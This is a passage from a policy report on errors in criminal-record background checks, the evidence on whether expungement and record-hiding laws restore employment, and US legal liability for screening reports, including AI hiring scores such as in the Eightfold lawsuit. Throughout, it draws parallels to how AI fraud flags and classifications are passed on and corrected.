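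If a company demands a closer match, it will miss the records of people who changed their names or whose birth dates a clerk mistyped, but if it accepts looser matches, it will pick up more strangers' records. This helps explain how the same reports could contain so many gaps and false charges. Sterling Infosystems, a large screening company, agreed to pay $2.5 million over records it had matched to people using names that weren't exactly those on the records, according to ClaimDepot's *Sterling Infosystems $2.5M Consumer Reports Settlement*. It admitted no wrongdoing. HR Dive mentions a separate 2023 case in which a job seeker sued the screening arm of the payroll company ADP for reporting him as a convicted murderer.

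An AI output can be attributed to the wrong person in two ways. The model may pick the wrong person, as face recognition software did with Kimberlee Williams. Or the model may be right about one person, but a recipient may add the result to the file of someone with the same name. A welfare agency identifies claimants by case number, but a tenant-screening company is unlikely to have that number and may match by name instead.

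### Missing outcomes, duplicates and misread offences

A company that copies a court's new filings gets the charge first. The outcome may come months later, in a different file, and the company has to fetch it and attach it to the right case. In 2010, one woman in the study tried to fill a forged prescription and then had a minor collision with a police officer's car. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder and other offenses. The judge dismissed the charges from the collision and substituted resisting arrest, but her regulated background check still showed two counts of attempted murder. She told the researchers that employers and landlords routinely turned her down.

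A fraud flag can just as easily reach other institutions without its outcome if the agency shares it before anyone has investigated. The problem may be worse for flags, because a court must eventually decide or close a case, while an agency may never resolve a flag.

Duplicates arise when a company buys the same case from two sources or treats each stage of a case as a separate event. The FTC and the CFPB alleged that until April 2021, TransUnion's tenant-screening business often listed developments in one eviction case separately, so that a tenant seemed to have faced several evictions. It changed the practice only after learning of the FTC's investigation. The regulators also alleged that it reported dismissed eviction cases without mentioning the dismissals, and included sealed cases.

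TransUnion and the subsidiary settled in October 2023 for $15 million, including $11 million to compensate consumers. TransUnion told WTOP that it had already changed how it reports evictions and expected the rest of the industry to follow (*TransUnion accused of illegal practice with rental background checks*, 2023). Duplicate records still lead to lawsuits. In one, described in Romero's *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (2026), a woman alleges that a report listed the same charges twice and that her employer told her to leave that day.

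AI systems can produce duplicate records even when companies don't copy from each other. If an agency reruns its fraud model every month on the same facts, the model may flag a claimant twelve times in a year. A recipient who sees the twelve dates may mistake them for twelve suspicious events.

Background checks can also misstate what an entry means. In 2014 Tony Taylor, who worked in security, carried his licensed handgun into Minneapolis City Hall without realising that the building contained a courthouse. He pleaded guilty to a felony that would become a misdemeanour if he completed three years of probation, which he did. In 2020 the screening company Inflection Risk Solutions reported him to Airbnb as a violent felon, and Airbnb banned him permanently. Inflection's report on his wife, who had the same conviction, listed it twice.

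The Appeal's *Background Check Industry Profits Off ‘Digital Punishment,’ Despite Flawed Data* describes the Taylors' case. Inflection had apparently kept the offence at its original level, although Minnesota law had since reduced it. The company agreed to pay $4 million to nearly 40,000 people, or about $100 each before legal fees.

According to the regulators, TransUnion's subsidiary made a similar mistake when it put the sum a landlord was demanding from a tenant under the column heading "Judgment Amount", as though a court had awarded it. AI scores are at least as easy to misread. A 2 may mean low risk on one vendor's scale and high risk on another's, and the recipient can't tell which from the number alone.

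### Why an expunged case can still appear

The following timeline shows how a dismissed shoplifting case could outlive its own deletion:

1. In January, a data company buys a county court's case records in bulk. The file includes the shoplifting case.
2. In February, the company sells a copy to a tenant-screening firm.
3. In March, a judge orders the case expunged, and the clerk deletes it from the court's system. Both companies still have it. Neither will hear of the order unless the court sends out lists of deleted cases or somebody complains.
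4. In June, a landlord orders a report, and the screening firm includes the case.
5. The following January, the data company buys a new bulk file, which no longer contains the case. If the company replaces its whole database, the case disappears. If it only adds new cases and updates those it finds in the file, the old entry stays.

A background check company can easily fail to delete an expunged record because it receives only a file with one case fewer, among perhaps hundreds of thousands, and no instruction to delete anything. A judge may have expunged the missing case, but the court may also have changed its numbering or exported the file badly. The court can't explain the gap in a public note because the note would reveal the expunged case.

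Court News Ohio reports that many companies copy a court's records only about once a year and that federal law sets no schedule for doing so. If judges grant expungements evenly through the year, a company that copies records annually will keep a deleted case for six months on average before it can notice the deletion.

The NCLC briefing on "zombie records" describes Helen Stokes, a tenant who had two arrests from disputes with her then husband. A court had dismissed and expunged both. When she was 63, two senior living centres refused her because a screening company reported the arrests more than six months after they had left the public record.

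Trevon Estes had paid his rent, but burglars stole the payment from the landlord's office, and the landlord filed to evict him. The landlord later admitted the mistake and asked the court to expunge the case. Nearly two years after that, a screening company reported the case to a prospective landlord, who turned Estes down. The same thing then happened with another landlord. Buying court records only once a year wouldn't explain such a long delay, so one of the companies that passed the record along had probably failed to remove the case when it received a newer file.

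A deleted entry can also come back. If a screening firm removes a case after a complaint but its supplier sends it again in the next delivery, the firm may load it as new. In a 2024 opinion, the CFPB pointed out that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires procedures to prevent this. It also said that a company without reasonable procedures to keep out expunged records was breaking the Act's rule on accuracy. The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but the Act did not change.

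According to the screening company JDP (2024), Damarcus Stewart sued another screening company, Accurate Background, for repeatedly reporting two misdemeanour convictions that a court had expunged. He said the reports had cost him several jobs. Accurate Background agreed to pay $487,000.

Nearly all of this applies to AI outputs, and copies of a score may go out of date even sooner because scores change more often than convictions do. A recipient may also have used a flag to train its own model, and deleting the flag from its files would not undo that training.

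### The industry's defence

The screening industry argues that the law already deals with these problems. In *Statement of the Professional Background Screening Association*, Sorenson (2021) told Congress on behalf of more than 700 companies that they are strictly regulated at every stage. They must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, and the standard for employment reports is stricter. The association adds that customers want accurate reports, which gives companies a commercial reason to be accurate as well as a legal one.

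The background-check industry argues that no complete national source of criminal records exists. In Roll Call's *FBI Database Is Anything but a Gold Standard for Employment Screening* (2014), its trade body objected to members of Congress who had praised the FBI's fingerprint files. The objection is reasonable. The Appeal cites two reports that found 50% to 80% of FBI records at least partly inaccurate or incomplete, and state repositories still lack the outcomes of many arrests. An employer that relied on fingerprint checks alone would see many old arrests without their outcomes.

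Gaps in official files don't explain why a company reports someone else's crimes under an applicant's name. Fingerprints are good for identifying the person, and court files for establishing what happened in the case. A company could check each match against the current court file before reporting it, which would catch many wrong outcomes and expunged cases and some mistaken identities. The obstacle is largely cost, since checking a record by hand is far more expensive than buying a copy.

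The claim about commercial pressure is weaker. An employer that hires someone whose conviction the report missed may find out at great expense. Sorenson mentions a trucking company that had to pay more than $54 million, partly for negligent hiring. An employer that rejects someone because of another person's conviction will probably never learn of the mistake, so it has no reason to complain to the screening company.

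Michelle Drake, one of Taylor's lawyers, says that these incentives lead companies to "over-report". The New Jersey results only partly support her claim, because the regulated company also missed half the charges on the state reports. Cheap data and loose matching would explain both kinds of error better than a preference for damaging reports.

### Seeing and disputing a report

The industry's main safeguard is the dispute process. Before rejecting an applicant because of a report, an employer must send the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can dispute any entry, and the screening company must investigate it again free of charge. If the employer then rejects the applicant, it must notify them again.

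This can work only if people see the report in time. The CFPB wrote in 2024 that consumers often see their reports only after a refusal, if at all. The advance copy rule applies to employment, so a tenant may first learn of a report when the landlord refuses the application. *The Harmful Impact of Online Criminal Histories* reports that many of the people Lageson interviewed did not know their online records existed until the records "popped up".

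Employers and screening companies may also fail to send required notices. *Judge OKs $2.4M PeopleFacts Background Checks Deal* (Muyskens, 2025) reports that a federal judge approved a $2.4 million settlement with the screening company PeopleFacts in October 2025. The settlement covers 21,047 people, according to *$2.4M PeopleFacts Settlement Ends Lawsuit Over Alleged Employment Background Check Violations*. PeopleFacts allegedly did not notify these people when it gave their criminal histories to employers. Some may still have received a copy from the employer, so the number who never saw their reports may be lower. In *Applicant alleges Lowe's pulled his offer over an unseen background check* (Romero, 2026), a man says he had already signed an offer letter from Lowe's when a report he never saw cost him the job.

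People who notice an error have to prove it quickly. Lageson told The Appeal that an employer might give an applicant ten days to go to the court, pay for a paper copy of the outcome and send it to everyone concerned. A federal judge said "no lay person could possibly be expected to comply" with the procedure. Some people in the New Jersey study preferred to leave the errors uncorrected.

The settlement with Accurate Background gives a rough idea of how few people get an error corrected. It covered only people who had disputed an expunged or similarly cleared record in a report issued between February 2020 and February 2023 and had obtained a corrected report. According to Top Class Actions' *Stewart v. Accurate Background LLC, et al* (2024), each was to receive at least $300, so the $487,000 fund could pay about 1,600 people at most, and fewer after legal fees. The settlement left out people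 who had the same error but never noticed it or gave up, so a small number of disputes is poor evidence that reports are accurate.

Winning a dispute may not save the job either. NCLC's *Broken Records*, an older report, found that employers frequently reject applicants even after a correction. The correction also applies to only one company's file, while hundreds of other companies may hold the same entry. In *Ants under the refrigerator*, Sharon Dietrich, a lawyer who helps people clear their records, warns clients that she can't promise an expunged case will vanish from every check. People could try to correct an error at its source if they knew who had supplied it, but the FTC alleged that TransUnion's subsidiary often failed to name its suppliers.

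Even a prompt and honest investigation might not correct a wrong AI classification, because an investigator normally compares the report with the original record. This worked for Taylor because the court's file showed a misdemeanour, and Inflection corrected its report. But if a welfare agency's model has wrongly flagged a claimant, the investigator will find the same flag in the agency's file and conclude that the report is accurate.

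## Whether clearing or hiding a record repairs the harm

Several American states have tried deleting criminal records to help people whom that label keeps out of work, and researchers have tracked the results through wage and tax data. The findings seem to conflict. People who asked a court to clear their record earned noticeably more afterwards, while people whose records were removed automatically mostly did not.

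### The hiring penalty

Researchers measure how a record affects hiring through *audit studies*, in which they send employers applications that differ in one detail, such as a conviction, and count the callbacks. In 2003 the sociologist Devah Pager found that a felony conviction cut callbacks by half. Race also affected callbacks. *Unmarked?* (Selbin, McCrary and Epstein, 2018) notes that employers called back 17% of Pager's white applicants with a record and 14% of the Black applicants without one.

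Christopher Uggen and colleagues tested a much milder record, a misdemeanour arrest that never led to a conviction. According to Agan and colleagues, the record lowered the callback rate by four percentage points, a relative drop of 10% to 14% depending on the applicant's race.

The penalty for a criminal record also depends on how an employer learns of it. In a survey experiment, *The mark or trace of a criminal record* found a substantial penalty when a background check revealed the record and a smaller one when an internet search did. Unexpectedly, the penalty for an official record was larger for white applicants than for Black applicants, though the paper also found that the racial gap in the penalty had been closing for 20 years.

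Agan and colleagues asked 505 people with hiring experience to imagine learning of a past criminal charge just before making a job offer. Half said they would not hire someone charged with misdemeanour drug possession in the previous year, even without a conviction. When the charge was seven years old and had not led to a conviction, 15% to 25% would refuse, depending on the charge. The question was hypothetical, and managers might act differently when filling a real vacancy.

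Agan and colleagues tracked people's employment by linking tax records to court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County, Texas. The table, from their online appendix, shows the share of people with any wages from an employer before and after their first known case. The later figures allow for ageing and changes in the economy.

| First case | People | Two years before | One year after | Five years after |
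|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour, no conviction | 160,072 | 76.8% | 74.5% | 71.6% |
| Felony, no conviction | 37,891 | 71.9% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 108,397 | 77.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| Felony conviction | 123,429 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 58.7% |

Employment fell by about five points even after a misdemeanour charge that did not lead to a conviction. The record may not have caused all of this fall. Addiction or illness can lead both to an arrest and to the loss of a job, prison keeps some people out of work, and some people face further charges later. But in these data employment fell in the year of the first case, with no clear decline beforehand, and the audit studies show independently that employers hold records against applicants.

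After a first charge, fewer people worked in finance, property and health care, where many jobs require a licence, and more worked for temporary employment agencies. According to *Centering Job Quality for Workers with Records* (2026), a report by the worker advocacy group NELP, temps typically do the same work as permanent staff for less pay and without training, benefits or job security.

### People who asked for expungement

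For *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), Prescott and Starr obtained expunged records from Michigan with the names removed. They explain their methods in a shorter article, *The Power of a Clean Slate*. Under Michigan law at the time, only people with exactly one conviction could apply for expungement. They had to wait five years without another conviction, and a judge could still refuse.

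Prescott and Starr identified almost 10,000 people who became eligible for expungement and whose sentences had not included jail or prison. Within five years, 6.5% of them had obtained one. Prescott and Starr estimate that fewer than 12% ever would.

Lawyers said that many people don't know the law exists or that it applies to them. Applying requires a form with 11 instructions, a fingerprint check, several trips to a police station and a courthouse, and about $100. The visits alone may deter someone with bad memories of the police.

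Only 4.2% of the people who got their records expunged had a new conviction within five years. Within one year, their wages were over 22% higher than their earlier wage trend would have predicted, mainly because people with little or no work found jobs. The chance of having any job rose by 13%. Prescott and Starr compared recipients before and after expungement, and adjusted for trends in their earlier employment and in Michigan's economy.

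Selbin and colleagues had found a similar improvement among clients of a free legal clinic in Oakland, California. They compared clients who had received help with clients who had not yet received it. They also found that people tended to come to the clinic after a period of unusually low earnings.

That timing makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Someone who normally earns $20,000 a year might lose a job, earn $12,000 and then apply to have a record cleared. If their earnings return to $20,000 the next year, expungement appears to have added $8,000, although their earnings might have recovered anyway. Economists call this pattern an "Ashenfelter dip", after the economist who described it in research on job training.

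Prescott and Starr considered this problem and gave two reasons to think most of the gain was real. First, wages began to rise when people received the expungement, not when they applied three to six months earlier. Second, people who received one soon after their five-year wait ended gained nearly as much as the rest. Their timing probably depended more on when they became eligible than on a recent job loss.

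### Records cleared without a request

*Clean Slate laws*, such as Pennsylvania's, clear eligible records without an application. The seven-year limit in the Fair Credit Reporting Act can have a similar effect on background checks without changing the court's file. Agan and colleagues tested both in a study circulated in 2024 and published in 2026 in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

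To study the seven-year limit, the researchers followed nearly 200,000 people in Maryland, New Jersey and Bexar County whose last charge had ended without a conviction and who had no convictions in the same jurisdiction. Seven years after that charge, a background check for most ordinary jobs should show nothing from that jurisdiction. Nobody chose this date in response to losing a job, which removes the main weakness of research on people who apply to have their records cleared.

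Employment might already have been rising as people recovered from the original case, so the researchers extended the existing trend. For example, if 70% of a group had wages in the fourth year and 71% in the fifth, the trend would predict 73% in the seventh, and only a higher figure would suggest that the limit had helped. They found no increase above the trend, either in the share of people with any wages or in the share earning above various thresholds.

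Maryland provided a second test because its law extends the seven-year limit to convictions for jobs that pay less than $20,000 a year. People in the Maryland data who had a record and a job earned $14,000 a year on average, which is below that threshold. Among about 110,000 people there whose last case had ended in conviction, employment did not rise when the convictions dropped off background checks. It also did not rise relative to employment in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Texas, where companies could keep reporting convictions.

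One possible explanation is that companies ignored the limit. Agan and colleagues checked this with data from one large background-check company, covering 288 employers and more than 11 million charges. It reported no charges older than seven years that had not led to a conviction. The limit is easier to obey than an expungement order because a company can work out a charge's age from its own files. Other companies may be less careful, however.

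The Pennsylvania test relied on a gap in the state's Clean Slate law. The first round of automatic sealing, between June 2019 and June 2020, excluded people who owed court fines or fees. Agan and colleagues studied about 46,000 people aged 18 to 25 who had been charged but never convicted. Some had their whole record sealed, while others kept an open record because they owed court debt.

The two groups differed somewhat. The people with sealed records were more likely to be Black and less likely to be male, and their charges were older. The researchers therefore compared how much employment changed in each group, rather than its level. If employment rose by two percentage points in both groups, they would conclude that sealing had made no difference.

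Sealing had no detectable effect. An analysis that left out Philadelphia, where very few people owed such debts, estimated that sealing raised the share of people with any wages by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 1.0.

The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* urges caution about this result. The organisation promotes such laws and helped to fund the research. It notes that Pennsylvania sealed the records around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which hit young workers especially hard, and that the study could not examine charges less than one to two years old. The state has also widened its law since then, dropping the rule about unpaid fines and fees and, in June 2024, beginning to seal some drug felonies.

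The point about the pandemic is fair, but it doesn't explain the seven-year results, because those records had dropped off checks by 2018. Research elsewhere also found little effect on employment. *Leaving the Past Behind* (Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum, 2025) studies a New Zealand law that automatically conceals the records of people who go seven years without a new conviction. Agan and colleagues report that an earlier version of that study found no effect on employment at the seven-year mark, and that a Massachusetts study found no benefit when the state limited access to older records.

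### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that people who apply to clear a record differ from those who don't. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two groups in one place under one law. In 2014 California voters passed Proposition 47, which reduced certain theft and drug-possession felonies to misdemeanours, including past convictions. In San Joaquin County, the public defender's office filed the paperwork for thousands of people without waiting for them to ask. It worked through its lists largely by last name, so the order had little to do with anyone's job prospects.

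Some people phoned to ask for a reduction, and the office handled their cases first but kept no list of the callers. The researchers worked out when the office had filed most of the petitions for each letter of the alphabet, and treated anyone whose petition was filed before then as a likely caller.

Among the 655 likely requesters, the share with any wages was 3.7 percentage points (12%) higher in the year of the reduction than in the year before, but the increase was only marginally significant. Among the 4,967 others, employment did not change significantly, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 3.6 points with 90% confidence.

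In the year before the reduction, the requesters earned $6,003 on average, compared with $7,920 for the others. Their employment had started to rise before the reduction took effect, so if the researchers had studied only the requesters, they might have credited the law with a recovery that was already under way.

This weakens the Michigan result but does not refute it. Employers can still find a misdemeanour conviction after a reduction, whereas an expungement is supposed to leave nothing for them to find. Michigan's recipients had one conviction each, while only about 8% of the Californians had just one felony in the county. The California study also used yearly tax data, which cannot show whether employment improved when people applied or a few months later, when they got the result.

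The averages also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose seven in every 100 eligible people would apply for expungement, and a clear record would raise their chance of having a job by ten percentage points but do nothing for the other 93. A law that cleared all 100 records would then raise average employment by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of the Pennsylvania estimate. Expungement may therefore help people seeking jobs that require a clean record, even if clearing everyone's record has little effect on average employment.

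The others may also have failed to benefit because they didn't know their felony was gone. The researchers tested this in a randomised experiment with 8,969 people whose convictions the county had reduced. The public defender's office tried to tell 4,610 of them by phone, letter, email or text message. Over the next two years, their employment was no better than that of people it had not tried to contact.

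But the office could confirm reaching only 1,175 people, about a quarter of the group. If nobody else got the message, a four-point gain among those people would appear as a gain of only one point across the whole group. More people probably read their letters, which would make the dilution smaller, but the experiment is still stronger evidence against a large effect of notification than against a modest one.

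### Scarring

Agan and colleagues think clearing a record often comes too late because of *scarring*, the lasting damage from an early refusal. By the time a court seals a charge, the person's CV may already show a long gap or a series of temporary jobs.

The California results partly support this. The estimated benefit of a reduction was greatest soon after conviction and shrank over time. For someone convicted in the same year, employment would rise by an estimated 5.4 percentage points, and the benefit was statistically significant for convictions up to about four years old. However, only 6.6% of the petitions concerned convictions less than seven years old, so these estimates rest on few people, and Agan and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

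Pennsylvania sealed the charges in the study an average of five to six years after they were filed, and none sooner than about 18 months. For young Black defendants, the researchers estimated that sealing a charge immediately would raise employment by 2.7 percentage points, and that the benefit would shrink as the charge aged. But nobody in the data had a charge sealed immediately, and the estimate was only marginally significant.

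Better evidence comes from gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app. Gig companies check criminal records but usually don't interview applicants or ask about past jobs, so a gap in employment matters much less. If scarring is the problem, clearing a record should help people get gig work even when it doesn't help them get other jobs.

Clearing or hiding a record did help some people get gig work. In California, the share of people doing gig work rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 0.2%, after their felony convictions were reduced. Uber normally rejected drivers with felony convictions but accepted people whose felonies had been reduced under Proposition 47. In the study of the seven-year limit, the share also rose by 0.4 points, from 0.3%. These are large proportional increases, but they amount to only about four extra workers per 1,000 people.

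The increase at the seven-year mark came mainly from people with convictions, and it was about as large in states where companies may report convictions indefinitely, so it is not clear evidence for the effect of the legal limit. Agan and colleagues suspect that gig companies apply their own seven-year cut-off. That would still fit the scarring hypothesis, since an old record stops mattering to the company either way.

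Research on debt has found a similar difference between early and late relief. Agan and colleagues cite an experiment in which cancelling medical debts more than a year after people incurred them had no effect on their finances or mental health. In another, a hospital cancelled debts before patients went home, and those patients used more health care afterwards.

Clearing records earlier could hide useful information from employers. In Bexar County, a recent charge strongly predicted another within five years, even if the first had not led to a conviction. Six years after their last case, people with a record were no more likely to commit a crime than a randomly chosen member of the population. A seven-year limit therefore hides little useful information from employers, but by the time it applies, much of the damage to a person's career may already have happened.

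### Other explanations

Employers may care less about old records, as the survey answers suggest, which would explain why removing a record after seven years changes little. Because this doesn't explain why employment stays low for years after a first charge, Agan and colleagues think scarring must also play a part.

Employers might also learn of a cleared record in other ways, such as searching the internet or asking the applicant. In 2015, New Jersey stopped employers from asking about records early in the hiring process. Agan and colleagues looked at the state after that change and still found no benefit from the seven-year limit. They accept that some employers search online, but this would explain the results only if most employers did it, which they consider impractical for large firms.

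In *Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, Rose and Shem-Tov linked criminal justice data to wage records and found that most of the earnings gap between people with and without criminal records existed before the first group acquired them. If so, even deleting a record immediately would close only a small part of the gap.

The researchers still found evidence that a record does harm. They compared people at their first conviction with people who were charged but not convicted, or charged later. People with a record were less likely to have a job, and their earning potential was lower at every firm. Moving to lower-paying firms explained little of the gap.

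This fits scarring reasonably well, since a worker who has lost experience is worth less to any employer. The comparison may also understate the full harm, because people who were charged but not convicted have a record too, and the tax data suggest that a charge alone does damage.

*Job Sorting and the Labor Market Effects of a Criminal Record* (Hjalmarsson, Lindquist and colleagues, 2025) found that adults in Sweden with criminal records earned about 30% less than otherwise similar adults. To isolate the record's effect, the study compared people charged for the first time with matched people who had been suspected of a similar offence. A record reduced employment at firms that rarely hired people with records, increased it at other firms, and lowered monthly wages. The record itself therefore does harm, although some of the gap has other causes.

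### Hiding the record at the start of hiring

A *ban-the-box* law leaves a criminal record in place but delays the employer's questions about it. The "box" is the one applicants tick on a job application if they have a record. Under a typical law, employers may not ask about criminal history on the form or in a first interview, but they may run a background check later. Supporters hope employers will be more willing to overlook an old conviction once they have met a good candidate.

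The main objection to hiding records is that employers may guess who has one. Suppose an employer wants to avoid people with records and believes that 30% of one group and 10% of another have one. If the form no longer asks, the employer may favour the second group, which economists call *statistical discrimination*. The 70% of the first group who have no record then lose the chance to show it.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the effect of hiding criminal records by sending about 15,000 invented job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws barred employers from asking about records on application forms. Among employers that had asked, white applicants had received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. Selbin and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the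 study, note that callbacks also rose for Black applicants, but by less than for white applicants.

According to Selbin and colleagues, Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen estimated that ban-the-box policies reduced the probability of employment by 5.1% for young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.9% for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. Unlike the experiment, their study compared real labour markets, where other things may have changed at the same time as the law.

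Agan and Starr acknowledged that their experiment measured callbacks, so it could not show who was hired. Supporters of the laws, including NELP, have criticised the research. A defender could also argue that employers, not the law, are responsible for the discrimination, and that the remedy is to enforce the existing ban on it. That is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't help a Black applicant without a record who loses a callback while enforcement remains weak.

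These laws may also do little for the people they are meant to help. Evan Rose found that a 2013 Seattle law that stopped employers from examining applicants' records until after an initial screening had a negligible effect on the employment of people with convictions. Employers may have run the same checks later, and people with convictions may already have been applying mainly to employers who would accept them. Agan and colleagues suggest that scarring could also help explain such results. Rose's study doesn't settle whether employers used race as a substitute for records, because it examined people who had records, not those whom employers wrongly suspected of having one.

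### Changing employers' reasons for refusing

Another approach is to address employers' reasons for rejecting people with records. Zoë Cullen, Will Dobbie and Mitchell Hoffman worked with an online platform that supplies businesses with short-term workers. They asked hiring managers at these businesses whether they would accept workers with a record. The answers affected which workers the platform could send, so managers had a reason to answer honestly. At first, 39% of the businesses were willing.

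The share of businesses willing to accept workers with a criminal record rose above 50% when the platform offered insurance against crime and damage, a single review of the worker's past performance, or a background check limited to the previous year. Wage subsidies could achieve a similar increase but cost much more. Agan and colleagues report that 51% of businesses would accept someone with a drug-related misdemeanour, but only 27% would accept someone with a drug-related felony.

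Working around people with records may also make employers more willing to hire them. Hjalmarsson and colleagues found that when a small Swedish firm took on a manager with this experience, the firm hired more people with records, with no detectable effect on productivity.

Support for the applicants themselves has been less successful. Agan and colleagues cite randomised evaluations of two American programmes for people leaving prison. One offered mentoring, training and help finding a job, and the other provided temporary work. Neither raised longer-term employment much.

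### What carries over to AI classifications

The most useful lesson for AI classifications is probably to check them before acting on them, because deleting them later may not undo the harm. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags a claimant and the welfare agency stops the payments at once. The claimant falls behind on rent and is evicted. If the agency deletes the flag two years later, the eviction is still on file for the next landlord to find. A caseworker who checked the flag before stopping the payments could have prevented both the missed rent and the eviction.

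Economists have tested whether clearing or hiding criminal records repairs the harm, but nobody has tested this in the same way with AI outputs, and the comparison is imperfect. Most people in these studies had actually faced a charge, and many had been short of work beforehand. Someone with a steady job who is wrongly flagged for a week may recover completely. Some refusals are also harder for others to discover than a gap in employment. For example, a landlord may never learn that a bank once refused to open an account for an applicant.

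In Michigan, only 6.5% of eligible people cleared a conviction that was hurting their job prospects, so a deployer shouldn't expect most wrongly flagged people to appeal if they have to start the process themselves. If the deployer follows only the people who appealed and finds them doing better a year later, it could also overestimate how much the appeal helped, because they might have recovered anyway.

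Hiding a classification from a recipient could lead to the same kind of guessing as ban-the-box laws. A landlord who can no longer see "previous benefit irregularity" might avoid everyone who receives benefits. That would do little for the flagged claimant and would harm many claimants whom the model never flagged. The risk is greatest when the recipient has a strong reason to want the information and an easy substitute for it.

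These studies mainly measured jobs and earnings. They did not measure whether people with cleared records found better housing, had better health, took more part in public life or stopped dreading background checks. Agan and colleagues say that clearing a record may bring such benefits, and the Clean Slate Initiative has called for research on several of them. People also have an interest in not being described falsely, so someone wrongly listed as a fraudster has good reason to want the entry removed even if no employer ever sees it.

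## Who is legally answerable for later uses

If a claimant loses a flat because of the welfare agency's fraud flag, the agency that produced the flag, the screening company that passed it on, and the landlord who acted on it have all contributed. American law puts most duties on the screening company. European law also applies to the organisation that produced the classification. Under either system, the claimant's chances of redress depend on how the flag was passed on and what kind of decision it influenced.

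### What counts as a consumer report

The main duties in the Fair Credit Reporting Act apply only to a "consumer report". Kistler and Bhaumik's complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over AI hiring scores, sets out the statutory definition. It has four elements:

- A consumer reporting agency communicates information about a person, in any form.
- The information bears on the person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living.
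- Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it as at least one factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for something.
- That something is consumer credit or insurance, employment, or another purpose the Act authorises, such as a tenancy.

A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply consumer reports to third parties, for a fee or on a cooperative non-profit basis. The definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" refer to each other, so a court has to consider them together. Neither definition depends on whether a clerk or a model produced the information.

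An agency may supply a report only for a permitted purpose, and must take reasonable steps to check who its customers are and why they want the report. It must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", show people their files on request, and investigate disputes. A wilful violation can cost $100 to $1,000 per person even if nobody proves a loss, and a court may add punitive damages.

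A permitted purpose is a much looser standard than an intended use. The Act lists broad categories such as credit and employment and doesn't require evidence that a score built for one works for the other. Some states restrict credit checks on job applicants, but elsewhere an agency can sell a credit-based score to any employer who follows the procedure.

A person may also be unable to sue in federal court over a false label until someone else receives it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the claims of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had marked as potential matches with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages for the false label because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The others had the same label in their files, but the Court found that it had not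 yet concretely harmed them.

### Intermediaries: the Eightfold case

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in a California state court under the Act and a similar state law. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case has since moved to federal court. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* that this could be the first case in which plaintiffs argue that an AI tool can lead to a violation of the Act.

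The software gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The complaint's description of the method draws on a post by an Eightfold engineer. A language model compares the wording of the job description with the applicant's CV, so that a data scientist at an insurer and a machine learning engineer at a finance start-up can count as similar. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills and the applicant's resemblance to people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into the score.

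Eightfold calls this a ranking by "likelihood of success", but the model may partly predict whom employers choose rather than who does the work well, because the outcomes Eightfold advertises include who got interviews, offers or jobs.

The third and fourth elements of the definition look easiest for the plaintiffs to show. The score exists to help employers decide whom to hire, and the complaint alleges that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates.

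On the second element, the plaintiffs point to Eightfold's privacy policy, which covers inferences about an applicant's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Eightfold says in its own documents that the Match Score is "not a stand-alone score for a candidate", because it measures fit with one particular job. The score probably still falls under the Act, since a judgement of someone's fit draws on their skills and career, and "personal characteristics" is a very broad phrase.

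The main dispute is over the first element. Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On this view, it is no more a consumer reporting agency than a company whose spreadsheet software an employer uses to sort applicants. In a later brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company said it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports.

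Kistler and Bhaumik reply that Eightfold does much more than process the employer's data. They allege that it adds information about applicants from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and keeps an applicant's data to evaluate the same person for other jobs later. Because each score concerns one job, the software would use the stored profile to calculate a new score for the next employer. An error in the profile could therefore affect every later application.

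The court may also have to consider the exclusion for reports containing only the reporting party's own transactions or experiences with the person. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) lists this as a possible defence. The defence would be hard to use if the plaintiffs prove their allegations, because a LinkedIn profile is not a transaction between the applicant and Eightfold.

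The argument for liability is stronger when outside data is added to a person's profile than when it is only used to train the model. If Eightfold adds a wrong job title to Kistler's profile, she needs to see and correct it, and the Act's procedures are meant for that. If the model only learned from the careers of a billion strangers, she has no entry of her own to dispute. Treating training data alone as enough would also turn many companies that sell models for judging people into consumer reporting agencies.

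The CFPB had taken the wider view in its 2024 circular, *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions*, which stated that the Act often governs such scores when employers obtain them from third parties. As quoted in the complaint, the circular said a company could qualify under the Act by collecting consumer data "in order to train an algorithm" that scores workers for employers, or by using data from other employers or public sources.

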